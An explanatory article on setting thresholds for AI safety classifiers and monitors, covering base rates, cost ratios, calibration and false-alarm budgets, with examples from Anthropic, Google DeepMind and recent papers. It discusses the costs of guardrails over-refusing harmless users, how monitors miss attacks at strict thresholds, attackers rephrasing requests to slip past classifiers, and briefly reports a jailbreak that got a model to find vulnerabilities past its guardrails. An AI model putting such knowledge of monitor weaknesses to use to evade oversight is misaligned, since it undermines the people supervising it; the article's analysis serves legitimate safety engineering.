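# Setting safety classifier thresholds when the costs of errors cannot be quantified

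## What a safety classifier's threshold decides

A safety classifier is a program, usually a small AI model, that reads what goes into or comes out of a larger AI model and gives each item a numerical score, which is higher the more harmful the item looks. The item might be a user's request, the model's answer, or a command that an AI agent (a model that operates software on its own) is about to run. The score has no effect until someone picks a threshold, the score at or above which the classifier flags an item, and decides what happens to flagged items.

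Developers use such classifiers as guardrails and as monitors. A guardrail checks a model's inputs or outputs and can stop or redirect them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes guardrails that block the company's model Claude Fable 5 from responding when a cybersecurity request looks dangerous. Another guardrail checks the riskier commands of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, before they run. This "auto mode" is standard on several subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A monitor watches an AI system's actions or conversations and flags cases for follow-up. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when the company released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it put a monitor for misaligned behaviour on all tool-using work in the external deployment.

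### How a score becomes a decision

A classifier can make two kinds of error. It can flag a harmless item, which is a false alarm, or let a harmful item through, which is a miss. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test suite for monitors, uses the same two rates. Each rate is calculated over only harmless or only harmful items, so neither changes merely because harmful items become rarer.

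Suppose the threshold drops from 3 to 2. The classifier still flags every item that scores 3 or more, but now it also flags those that score between 2 and 3. Some of these additional items are harmful and others are harmless, and the classifier has only their scores to tell them apart. The miss rate therefore falls and the false-alarm rate rises. Raising the threshold does the reverse.

Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign. It calls this band of requests a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic again accepted that the classifiers would block some benign or borderline uses.

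Each threshold produces one pair of false-alarm rate and miss rate, called its operating point. The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection theory) plots every operating point a classifier can reach, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful items caught on the vertical axis. It runs from flagging nothing to flagging everything, which catches all the harm but is useless. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of calling everything with a large red nose a clown, which finds every clown but also mislabels Rudolph the reindeer.

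Some systems have more than one threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a classifier for Google's Gemini models that has two. Inputs that score between them go to a language model, which uses more compute than the classifier, so widening that middle band increases the compute needed. The whole system still has one false-alarm rate and one miss rate on any given body of traffic.

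### A numerical example

Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day, and the prevalence of harmful requests is 1 in 100,000. It then receives 100 harmful requests and 9,999,900 harmless ones each day. The classifier's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) for each group, with mean 0 for harmless requests, mean 3 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The cost ratio, meaning the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm, is somewhere between 1,000 and 1,000,000, and nobody can narrow that range.

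With the threshold at about 3.09, the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, because only 0.1% of a standard bell curve lies above that point. That comes to about 10,000 false alarms a day among the harmless requests. The threshold is just above the average harmful score of 3, so the classifier catches 46 of the 100 harmful requests and misses 54.

That makes about 10,046 flags a day, of which 46 are for harmful requests. Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is about 0.5%. A reviewer would have to read more than 200 flags for each harmful request.

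The classifier is quite good. Given a random harmful request and a random harmless one, it scores the harmful one higher 98.3% of the time. (This probability equals the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, the most common one-number summary of a classifier.) The problem arises because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to 1. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.999% of the time.

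### What low prevalence does to precision

The general relation comes from Bayes' rule. Write p for the prevalence, d for the share of harmful items caught and f for the false-alarm rate. Then:

precision = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

When p is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is tiny as well. Axelsson worked this out for software that detects break-ins to computer networks. Real incidence data were hard to find, so Axelsson used assumptions close to those above, with 20 of a million log records a day belonging to an intrusion, a prevalence of 2 in 100,000. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, even a detector that caught every intrusion would be right in only about 2% of its alarms. For two thirds of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach that rate while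 catching at least half of the intrusions.

The same arithmetic applies in tests of AI monitors. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of the agent's runs were attacks, 7.6% of the detector's flags would be correct, and if 0.1% were attacks, only 0.4% would be. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) used language models to judge whether other models were manipulating people. Its precision had already fallen sharply at a prevalence of 5%, which is 5,000 times the prevalence in the numerical example.

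In the study of hijacked agents, several detectors flagged "hard negatives", harmless runs that resemble attacks, more often than ordinary harmless runs, a difference that a single bell curve hides. Measured precision therefore depends on the kind of harmless traffic included as well as the amount.

### Moving along a curve and getting a better one

Lowering the threshold in the example from 3.09 to 2.33 moves the classifier to a new point on the same curve. It now catches 75 of the 100 harmful requests instead of 46, but the false-alarm rate rises to 1%, or about 100,000 false alarms a day. If engineers instead retrain the classifier so that harmful requests score 4 on average rather than 3, and leave the threshold at 3.09, it catches 82 of the 100 with the same 10,000 false alarms as before. Retraining produces a new curve, and engineers can prefer it without deciding how many false alarms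 a miss is worth.

A new curve is easiest to see in practice when one error rate is held fixed. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did roughly this at Anthropic, comparing an older guardrail that judged a model's answers in isolation with a newer one that reads each answer together with the request. They set both thresholds so that each guardrail refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and then paid people to attack them. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the older guardrail over 695,000 attempts and 2 in the newer one over 226,000, or a little under half as many per attempt. Two is a small count and the guardrails protected different Claude models, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The newer guardrail cost about 50% more to run. A later version combined several classifiers, flagged 0.05% of live traffic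 where the original system had refused 0.38%, and resisted attackers better than anything else the team tested.

Announcements often combine the two kinds of change. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier that guards Fable 5 against misuse in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports about 85% fewer fallbacks, cases where the system sends a flagged request to a less capable model. But the company had also rewritten the rules for what counts as benign, and it said about misses only that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Some of the reduction surely comes from a better classifier, but outsiders can't tell how much without miss rates from before and after.

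Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a fast filter, instructed to err toward blocking, flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. The full system flags 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of dangerous ones. It adds a slower classifier that reasons about whatever the filter flagged, so the difference in rates doesn't come from a change in threshold alone. Both miss rates are based on only 52 real dangerous actions, and a 95% confidence interval around the 17% runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

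An AUROC averages over the whole curve, including thresholds no developer would use. One monitor in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of its targets at a threshold certified to keep false alarms within 5%. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that some detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safeguards, had a high AUROC but caught few examples of a particular family of attack at a strict threshold.

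### Why nobody can state the costs

A better classifier still needs a threshold, and the usual way to choose one is to weigh the cost of a miss against the cost of a false alarm. Provost and Fawcett pointed out in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* that these costs are seldom known precisely, even in commercial work. One of their main examples was fraud, where a miss at least involves a sum of money taken from an account. AI misuse provides much less information for estimating these costs.

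The harm from a missed misuse attempt is hard to quantify. Anthropic justified blocking almost all biology queries at Fable 5's launch by saying that misuse "could potentially be catastrophic", which is a reason for caution but doesn't measure the harm. Even after a known failure, people disagree about how bad it was. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its guardrails. After learning of their report, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both for all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic classed the bypass as minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the argument is fair, because a miss does less harm when the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic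 also acknowledged that the industry has no agreed way to describe the severity of a jailbreak, and proposed a scoring scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Such a scheme could rank jailbreaks by severity, but it wouldn't determine how many chemistry students it is acceptable to block to prevent one severe jailbreak.

Experience doesn't establish the average cost of a miss, because that average depends on events that almost never happen. Suppose a false alarm costs $1 and a catastrophe costs $10 billion. If one miss in 10 million leads to catastrophe, the average miss costs $1,000. If one in 100,000 does, it costs $100,000. The example service has 54 misses a day, or about 20,000 a year. At the lower rate, a year without a catastrophe is nearly certain, and at the higher rate its probability is still about 82%. Such a year is therefore weak evidence about which rate is right,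 even though the two imply cost ratios that differ by a factor of 100.

No one knows how often misuse happens, either. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers only actors whom the company has observed abusing AI. A developer who confirms 46 harmful requests in a day cannot tell from the flags alone whether there were 100 or 1,000. Classifiers also can't flag misuse when they are off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes conversations that ran without bioweapon classifiers between May 2025 and April 2026.

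Developers seldom measure how much false alarms harm users, although false alarms are plentiful, which should make the harm easier to measure. The harm also depends on what happens after the flag. Anthropic says a false alarm in auto mode usually leads to one retry. A researcher whose request is refused, however, may give up on the task. One of the few public measurements is a by-product of benchmarking. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 55.56% once refusals counted as failures. That is a large drop on harmless questions, but it only counts exam answers and doesn't measure what an answer would have been worth to someone doing real work.

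The two errors also affect different people. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper on an earlier generation of Anthropic's guardrails, reports a false-alarm rate of 1.50% on the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26.05% on the much harder chemistry questions in GPQA. A classifier with a low average false-alarm rate can therefore have a very high rate for specialists. A miss may harm people who have never used the product. So a cost ratio includes a judgement that better measurement won't provide, about how much one group's inconvenience counts against another group's safety.

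### Unknown costs are not unknown prevalence

Prevalence is uncertain too, and this uncertainty is easily confused with uncertainty about costs because both enter the same calculation. The expected-cost formula that Provost and Fawcett use multiplies the cost of a miss by the prevalence, so when harmful items are rare, overestimating the prevalence tenfold distorts the choice of threshold about as much as overestimating the cost ratio tenfold.

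A developer could estimate prevalence by labelling a random sample of traffic, but no amount of labelling would settle the costs of errors. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, the sample would have to be large, since a million requests would contain about ten harmful ones, and reviewers would still have to recognise them. For misbehaviour by the model itself, even a rough figure is hard to find. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can predict unethical actions, used the rate of malicious user queries, 8%, as its closest available proxy. Prevalence also affects precision at a given threshold, whereas the cost ratio does not. If the prevalence in the example were 1 in 10,000, precision at the 3.09 threshold would rise from about 0.5% to about 4%.

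The numerical example fixes the prevalence and leaves only the cost ratio unknown, but the threshold is still hard to choose. Lowering it from 3.09 to 2.33 catches about 29 more harmful requests a day and adds about 90,000 false alarms, or roughly 3,150 for each extra catch. That change is well worthwhile at a cost ratio of 1,000,000 but not at 1,000.

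## Calculating a threshold from a cost ratio

Whether catching one more harmful request justifies 3,150 extra false alarms depends on the cost ratio. If someone is willing to state that ratio, the best threshold follows from a few lines of algebra. The algebra is uncontroversial, so most of the difficulty is in finding the ratio.

### Deriving the rule

Take the cost of one false alarm as the unit, so that a miss costs R units, where R is the cost ratio. Let q be the probability that a particular item is harmful, given its score. Flagging the item is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is 1 − q. Letting it through is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of that is q × R. Flagging is at least as cheap when q × R is no smaller than 1 − q, which rearranges to:

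flag when q ≥ 1 / (1 + R)

At a cost ratio of 1,000, the classifier should flag any request with at least a 0.1% probability of harm, even though 999 out of 1,000 requests at that threshold are harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), the usual citation for this rule, gives the example of a bank that rationally refuses a large credit card transaction although it is most likely legitimate.

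The rule needs a probability, and Bayes' rule supplies one from the score. Write p for the prevalence, as before. The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times more common that score is among harmful items than among harmless ones. Then:

q / (1 − q) = p / (1 − p) × likelihood ratio

The left side is the odds that the item is harmful, and flagging is right when those odds are at least 1/R. Substituting gives:

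flag when likelihood ratio ≥ (1 − p) / (p × R)

When p is tiny, 1 − p is practically 1, so only the product of prevalence and cost ratio matters.

### Four cost ratios in the numerical example

The prevalence in the example is 1 in 100,000, so the likelihood ratio has to reach about 100,000 / R. With two bell curves centred on 0 and 3, a score s has a likelihood ratio of e^(3s − 4.5). A score of 1.5, halfway between the two averages, is equally common in both groups, and each further point multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 20. Solving for s gives:

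threshold = 1.5 + ln(required likelihood ratio) / 3

| Cost ratio | Flag at a probability of harm of about | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | False alarms a day | Misses a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.04 | 0.12% | 51% | 12,000 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 2.27 | 1.2% | 23% | 117,000 | 23 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 668,000 | 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.73 | 23% | 1.2% | 2.3 million | 1 |

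Each tenfold rise in the cost ratio lowers the threshold by 0.77 points, but the effect on users varies widely. Raising the ratio from 1,000 to 10,000 catches 28 more harmful requests a day and adds about 105,000 false alarms. Raising it from 100,000 to 1,000,000 catches five or six more and adds about 1.65 million.

If the guardrail blocks everything it flags, the service in the first row lets through half of the attacks, and the service in the last row refuses nearly a quarter of its harmless requests. Both thresholds are optimal for their cost ratios. A developer who knows only that the ratio is between 1,000 and 1,000,000 can rule out almost none of the thresholds worth considering.

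### Which costs belong in the ratio

Correct decisions can also have costs, such as the time a reviewer spends on a correctly flagged attack. Elkan's general formula therefore uses four costs, one for each combination of decision and truth. The cost of a miss is then the cost of letting a harmful item through minus the cost of flagging it, and the cost of a false alarm is the cost of flagging a harmless item minus the cost of letting it through. The threshold depends only on the ratio of these two differences, so nobody has to express either in dollars.

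The subtraction is easy to get wrong. A dataset of German loan applicants includes a table that assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to turning away someone who would have repaid, and 0 to either correct decision. Elkan showed that the table is incoherent, because a bank that refuses a loan has the same cash flow whoever the applicant was. This error doesn't affect the threshold, since the differences are still 5 and 1. But if the bank counted the lost profit on each good customer it refused as a cost of 1, and also counted the profit on each good customer it accepted as a gain of 1, it would be counting the same money twice, and the cost ratio would fall from 5 to 2.5. A developer can make this mistake by counting the help a blocked student loses as a cost of blocking, and then counting the same help again as a benefit of answering.

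Costs also vary from item to item. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. For a $100 transaction, approving fraud is $120 worse than refusing it, and refusing a legitimate transaction is $22 worse than approving it. The cost ratio is about 5.5, so the bank should refuse when the probability of fraud reaches 15%. For a $10,000 transaction, the ratio is about 46 and the bank should refuse at 2.1%. A single ratio for "cybersecurity misuse" similarly averages over a clumsy phishing email and a working attack on a hospital, but misuse requests have no dollar amount from which to calculate separate ratios.

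### Why the probabilities have to be calibrated

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that about 1% of the items it gives a 1% probability of harm are harmful. The rule compares q with 1 / (1 + R), so a miscalibrated classifier will flag the wrong items even if the cost ratio is right.

One common cause is training on a set with far more harmful examples than real traffic contains, which makes the classifier's probabilities fit that set. Elkan's correction amounts to multiplying the classifier's odds of harm by the true prevalence odds and dividing by the prevalence odds in the training data. Suppose a classifier trained on data that was half harmful gives a request a 99.9% probability of harm. At a true prevalence of 1 in 100,000, the corrected probability is about 1%, which is still ten times the threshold for flagging at a cost ratio of 1,000. The correction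 assumes that only the proportion of harmful requests has changed and that harmful requests still look as they did in training. That assumption fails when attackers learn to phrase requests more innocently.

Overconfidence is another cause. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks. All six general-purpose models in the main comparison were overconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by one fitted number per model, reduced their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. For Llama-3.1-8B the fitted number was 9.0, which turns a stated probability of 99.9% into about 68%. The correction doesn't change how a model ranks items by harmfulness.

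But about half of Hu's items were harmful, and good calibration on such a balanced benchmark is weak evidence of good calibration at the probabilities that matter in the numerical example, which are between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. To check that items with a stated probability of 1 in 10,000 are harmful about that often, a developer would need to label tens of thousands of them.

A developer can choose a threshold without relying on the classifier's probabilities by trying many thresholds on labelled data, adding up the cost of the errors at each, and keeping the one with the lowest total. Elkan recommended this empirical approach for naive Bayes classifiers, whose probabilities tend to be too extreme although they usually rank items correctly. The labelled data have to resemble real traffic, or the developer has to reweight them to match the real prevalence. Scikit-learn, a widely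 used machine-learning library, has a tool that automates the search using costs the user supplies.

The cost ratio also affects which classifier to use. Hu compared the moderators at their default settings with the same expected-cost formula. OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful items but had the lowest expected cost when at most 5% of the content was harmful, because it raised relatively few false alarms. Heavier penalties for misses favoured models that missed fewer harmful items. But even OLMo-2-7B had a false alarm rate of 9.8%. At the prevalence in the numerical example and a cost ratio of 1,000, those false alarms alone would cost about ten times as much as flagging nothing and missing every attack.

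### The weights behind Google DeepMind's probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which Google DeepMind published in January 2026, gives the weights used in one such calculation. The probes are small classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to score prompts for cyberattack content. The team chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, 5 for the miss rate, and 2 for the false-alarm rate on harmless security questions. The paper lists no harmless security questions among the data used to choose thresholds, so the weight of 2 affected only the scoring of finished classifiers.

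At first sight, 50 to 5 looks like a judgement that a false alarm is ten times worse than a miss. But these are weights on rates, and the two rates cover groups of very different size. In the numerical example, one percentage point of the false-alarm rate is about 100,000 requests a day, while one percentage point of the miss rate is a single request. Under the 50:5 weighting, one point of false alarms counts as much as ten points of misses, so 100,000 false alarms count as much as ten misses. One miss is therefore worth about 10,000 false alarms. In general:

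cost ratio = (weight on miss rate / weight on false-alarm rate) × (1 − p) / p

At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the same weights would imply a cost ratio of only about 100. The team justified the weights partly by saying that "true negatives are very rare", evidently meaning attacks. So the weights combine an assumption about prevalence with a judgement about cost, and nobody can work out the cost judgement without knowing the assumed prevalence.

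The weight of 2 is even easier to misread. The team explained that occasional false alarms on security questions were acceptable, and the weight is 25 times lower than the one for ordinary traffic. But if security questions make up 1% of harmless requests, one false alarm on a security question counts about four times as much as one on an ordinary request, because each false alarm raises the rate more in a smaller group. A false alarm on a security question counts for less only if security questions make up more than about 4% of harmless traffic.

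The team had originally given the miss rate a weight of 1. This seemed to produce fewer false alarms but "extremely high false negative rates", and the team raised the weight to 5. The paper reports both sets of results. For the probe that the team selected for further experiments, they were:

| Error rate on test data | Miss weight of 1 | Miss weight of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 0.21% | 0.7% |
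| False alarms, short harmless security questions | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Misses, short attack prompts | 17% | 8.6% |
| Misses, attacks spread over several turns | 39% | 26% |
| Misses, attacks that Gemini rewrote as stories | 70% | 42% |

At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, the revision raised the implied cost ratio from about 2,000 to about 10,000. On short prompts, it would add roughly 6,000 false alarms for each extra attack caught, a good trade at the new ratio and a bad one at the old. (The team also used the weighted measure to pick the best of 100 training runs for each probe, so some of the change may come from a different run rather than a different threshold.)

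The revision also changed the ranking of classifiers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team tried as a classifier, came eighth under the old weights and first under the new ones. Its error rates were identical in both comparisons because it answers yes or no and has no threshold to adjust. A probe that missed 92% of attacks hidden in very long prompts came third under the old weights.

The team raised the weight once, in response to very high miss rates. The paper gives no new estimate of the harm from a missed attack to explain the increase. Adjusting the weight this way is sensible, since people often recognise a bad outcome more reliably than they can quantify its harm. But the weights can't independently justify the threshold, because the team chose them partly in reaction to the error rates from the earlier weights.

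### Getting a ratio from people

One could ask the people in charge how many harmless requests they would block to stop one harmful request, but it is easier for them to look at pairs of operating points and say which they prefer. Suppose a manager prefers the second row in the table of four cost ratios to the first. That means accepting about 105,000 more false alarms to catch 28 more harmful requests, which implies a cost ratio of at least 3,700. If the same manager declines to move to the third row, which would add about 551,000 false alarms to catch 16 or 17 more harmful requests, the ratio is at most about 33,000, and the range of possible ratios has narrowed from thousandfold to ninefold.

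These answers may be unreliable. Laidlaw and Russell (2021) warn in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that people may find such comparisons difficult to judge in the abstract. They cite the description-experience gap, the finding that people choose differently when they read about risks than when they learn about them from experience. Managers can get some experience of false alarms by reading complaints, but hardly any will have lived through a catastrophe that began with a harmful request the classifier missed. The wording may also affect the answers, since a false-alarm rate of 1.2% sounds more tolerable than 117,000 wrongly blocked requests a day.

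The alternative is to infer the ratio from decisions people have already made. If a reviewer suspends accounts whenever the probability of misuse is at least 2%, the reviewer is acting as though a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm. Laidlaw and Russell worked out when this inference succeeds, and found that it needs uncertain cases. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, so an observer learns nothing from that decision about how someone weighs freedom against public health. The decision about a traveller with symptoms and no test result is more informative. An observer needs more decisions to locate the threshold when fewer cases fall near it. Under certain assumptions, the method works even for people who decide imperfectly, for instance by ignoring some of the evidence.

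Inferring a cost ratio from past decisions is difficult for safety classifiers because the observer must know how probable harm was in each case, and calibrated probabilities are hard to get at low prevalence. The inferred ratio is also the one people acted on, which may not be one they would defend. An observer who inferred Google DeepMind's cost ratio from its first set of thresholds would have recovered a figure that the team abandoned. Every threshold implies some ratio, even if the developer chose it only to limit false alarms.

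### From a cost ratio to a number of tests

The same algebra applies to the decision whether to release a model. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a developer who runs a set of adversarial prompts on a model, gets no harmful answers, and must judge whether the model's true rate of harmful answers is at some unacceptable level or at half that level. The loss ratio is the loss from releasing an unsafe model divided by the loss from delaying a safe one. The developer should release the model only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 divided by the loss ratio.

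If a regulator thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds, the tests have to shift the odds by a factor of 100. Each harmless answer shifts them a little, and the shift is smaller when the harm is rarer. Kaur calculates that the regulator needs 915 prompts, all with harmless answers, if the unacceptable rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. The prompts must be roughly independent, and Kaur points out that real test sets often contain many variations on a few templates, which provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts.

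This evidence threshold follows algebraically from a hypothetical regulator's loss ratio of 100 and from even starting odds. Both inputs are judgements, although Kaur describes the threshold as "not arbitrarily chosen by hand". The sample size grows only with the logarithm of the loss ratio, so raising the ratio from 100 to 1,000,000 triples the number of prompts, to about 27,600 at a rate of 0.1%. In the guardrail example, raising the cost ratio from 1,000 to 1,000,000 multiplies the false alarms by almost 200. A rough guess at the ratio is therefore much more useful for planning a test than for setting a guardrail's threshold.

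### Who should make the value judgement

Philosophers of science argued about this use of costs long before safety classifiers existed. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, assumed that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner concluded that value judgements are part of science and wanted scientists to make them openly. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the argument to machine learning. Researchers who conclude from a prediction contest that life outcomes are hard to predict may discourage useful policies, and those who wrongly conclude the opposite may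 encourage harmful ones.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report the probability of a hypothesis and let the people who use it make their own decisions, rather than accept or reject the hypothesis themselves. Suppose a test gives some probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. That probability might be high enough for a veterinarian to inoculate a pet monkey but too low for a physician to inoculate a child. If the scientist declares the batch either safe or unsafe, the answer will be wrong for one of them. Applying the strictest standard to everybody doesn't help, because it gives the wrong answer for every user with less at stake.

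Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that to report a probability of 98%, a scientist must accept the hypothesis that the probability is 98%, which also requires judging whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey responded that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the strongest against the proposal. He also admitted that the proposal would be hard to carry out and didn't resemble ordinary science, in which textbooks list Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability to them.

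For safety classifiers, Jeffrey's division of labour is attractive and partly workable. The maker of a moderation model can supply probabilities and let a children's homework app and a computer security firm set different thresholds. Within a single company, engineers can report a table of operating points and let someone responsible for the consequences choose a row. Rudner's objection still applies to the table, because the engineers have to decide which harmless traffic to count, what prevalence to assume, and how to label borderline requests. The seven benchmarks that Hu combined use different notions of unsafe content, and Hu kept each benchmark's own labels instead of imposing a single policy. If labellers disagree about whether a chemistry question is harmful, the reported miss rate can depend on whose label is used, even before anyone considers how serious a miss is.

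## Setting a limit on false alarms

A developer who can't state a cost ratio may still know how many false alarms are acceptable. The developer can then set a false-alarm budget, which is an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, before choosing a threshold. The best threshold is the lowest one that stays within the budget, because a lower threshold never catches fewer harmful items. Choosing it doesn't require estimating the harm from missed items. In the numerical example, a budget of 0.1% gives a threshold of 3.09, which produces about 10,000 false alarms a day and catches 46 of the 100 harmful requests.

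The approach comes from statistics. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), Neyman and Pearson gave up on learning whether each separate hypothesis is true and looked for rules that would seldom be wrong in the long run. They recalled Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner. Whether it is worse to convict the innocent or acquit the guilty depends on the punishment, the danger from released criminals and current ethical views. Mathematics could show how to control the two risks, but striking the balance "must be left to the investigator". Neyman and Pearson had already written, in *On the Use and Interpretation of Certain Test Criteria* (1928), that an investigator's reasons for accepting or rejecting a hypothesis can "very rarely be expressed in numerical terms".

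### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Suppose the false-alarm rate may not exceed α. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the rule that catches the most harmful items within this limit flags every item whose likelihood ratio is above a cutoff c and no item whose ratio is below c. The cutoff is set to bring the false-alarm rate to exactly α. If flagging all the items with a ratio of exactly c would push the rate above α and flagging none would leave it below α, the rule flags a random fraction of them.

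Flagging a group of items uses up some of the permitted false alarms and catches some harmful items. The group's likelihood ratio is the increase in the catch rate per unit increase in the false alarm rate. The best plan is to flag the groups with the highest ratios first and stop when the false alarm limit is reached.

The proof compares the likelihood-ratio rule with any rival that has the same false-alarm rate. Apart from the items that both rules flag, each rule must flag the same share, h, of all harmless items. The items that only the likelihood-ratio rule flags each have a likelihood ratio of at least c, so they include a share of at least c × h of all harmful items. The items that only the rival flags each have a ratio of at most c, so they include a share of at most c × h. The rival therefore can't catch more harmful items.

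In the numerical example, the likelihood ratio rises with the score, so a single threshold on the score is the best possible rule. If another classifier gave harmful requests much more widely spread scores than harmless ones, a very low score could also be suspicious, and no single threshold would be optimal.

The rule for a known cost ratio is also a cutoff on the likelihood ratio. *Imbalanced classification* (Feng, Zhou and Tong, 2020) notes that the two approaches compare the same probability with a cutoff but differ in where the cutoff comes from.

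Radar engineers were early users of this idea, in constant-false-alarm-rate detectors. These detectors measure the background noise around each point they scan and adjust their threshold to match, so rain or rough seas don't fill the operator's screen with false echoes.

### Which error to limit

The lemma also holds with the two errors swapped, and most of the literature that applies it to classifiers limits the more serious error. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) gives the example of cancer diagnosis, where one would limit the share of cancers missed and then minimise the share of healthy patients falsely diagnosed. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (Zhang, Tian and Li, 2026) also places the limits on errors in high-risk classes.

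AI guardrails usually limit false alarms, even though a missed attack is generally worse than a wrongly refused question. When Anthropic compared two generations of its guardrails, it set both to refuse 0.1% of real conversations and set no limit on the number of successful attacks.

The limit is set on false alarms because harmless examples are easier to collect than future attacks. A service with ten million requests a day can collect as many harmless examples as it needs, and next week's harmless requests will mostly resemble this week's. Nobody can sample next week's attacks, and attackers may be studying the guardrail to get past it. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds for phishing filters from legitimate emails alone. It notes that an attacker who rewrites a phishing email can lower the share of attacks caught but can't change how often the filter flags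 legitimate mail. An attacker could still break the limit by tampering with the sample of legitimate emails.

A limit on misses can also cause too many false alarms. In the numerical example, catching 99% of harmful requests takes a threshold of about 0.67, which flags a quarter of harmless requests, or 2.5 million a day. That threshold is optimal only at a cost ratio of about 1.2 million, which is above the range. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model rate the risk of 125 deliberately difficult actions by a coding agent. Catching every dangerous action required sending nearly every safe action to a human as well.

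### Why matching the budget on a sample isn't enough

A threshold that keeps false alarms within the limit on a sample of harmless items can still exceed it on new ones. Tong and colleagues simulated this with a limit of 5%. They drew 1,000 data sets of 1,000 items each from distributions they had specified, so they could calculate the true error rate of any threshold. From each data set, they chose the lowest threshold that flagged no more than 5% of the harmless items. About half the thresholds broke the limit, because a sample rate of 5% is about as likely to underestimate the true rate as to overestimate it. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several parts of the sample, did no better.

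When a threshold is tuned on few examples, its false alarm rate on new data can exceed the limit by a large margin. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), settings chosen to refuse at most 10% of harmless prompts in the tuning data refused 14.0% of harmless prompts held back for testing.

Tong and colleagues proposed what they call an umbrella algorithm, because it works with any classifier that produces a score. For a guardrail it has four steps:

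1. Set aside n harmless examples that played no part in training the classifier.
2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each position k in the list, calculate the probability that using the kth score as the threshold would break the budget.
4. Use the lowest position for which that probability is no more than a chosen tolerance, such as 5%.

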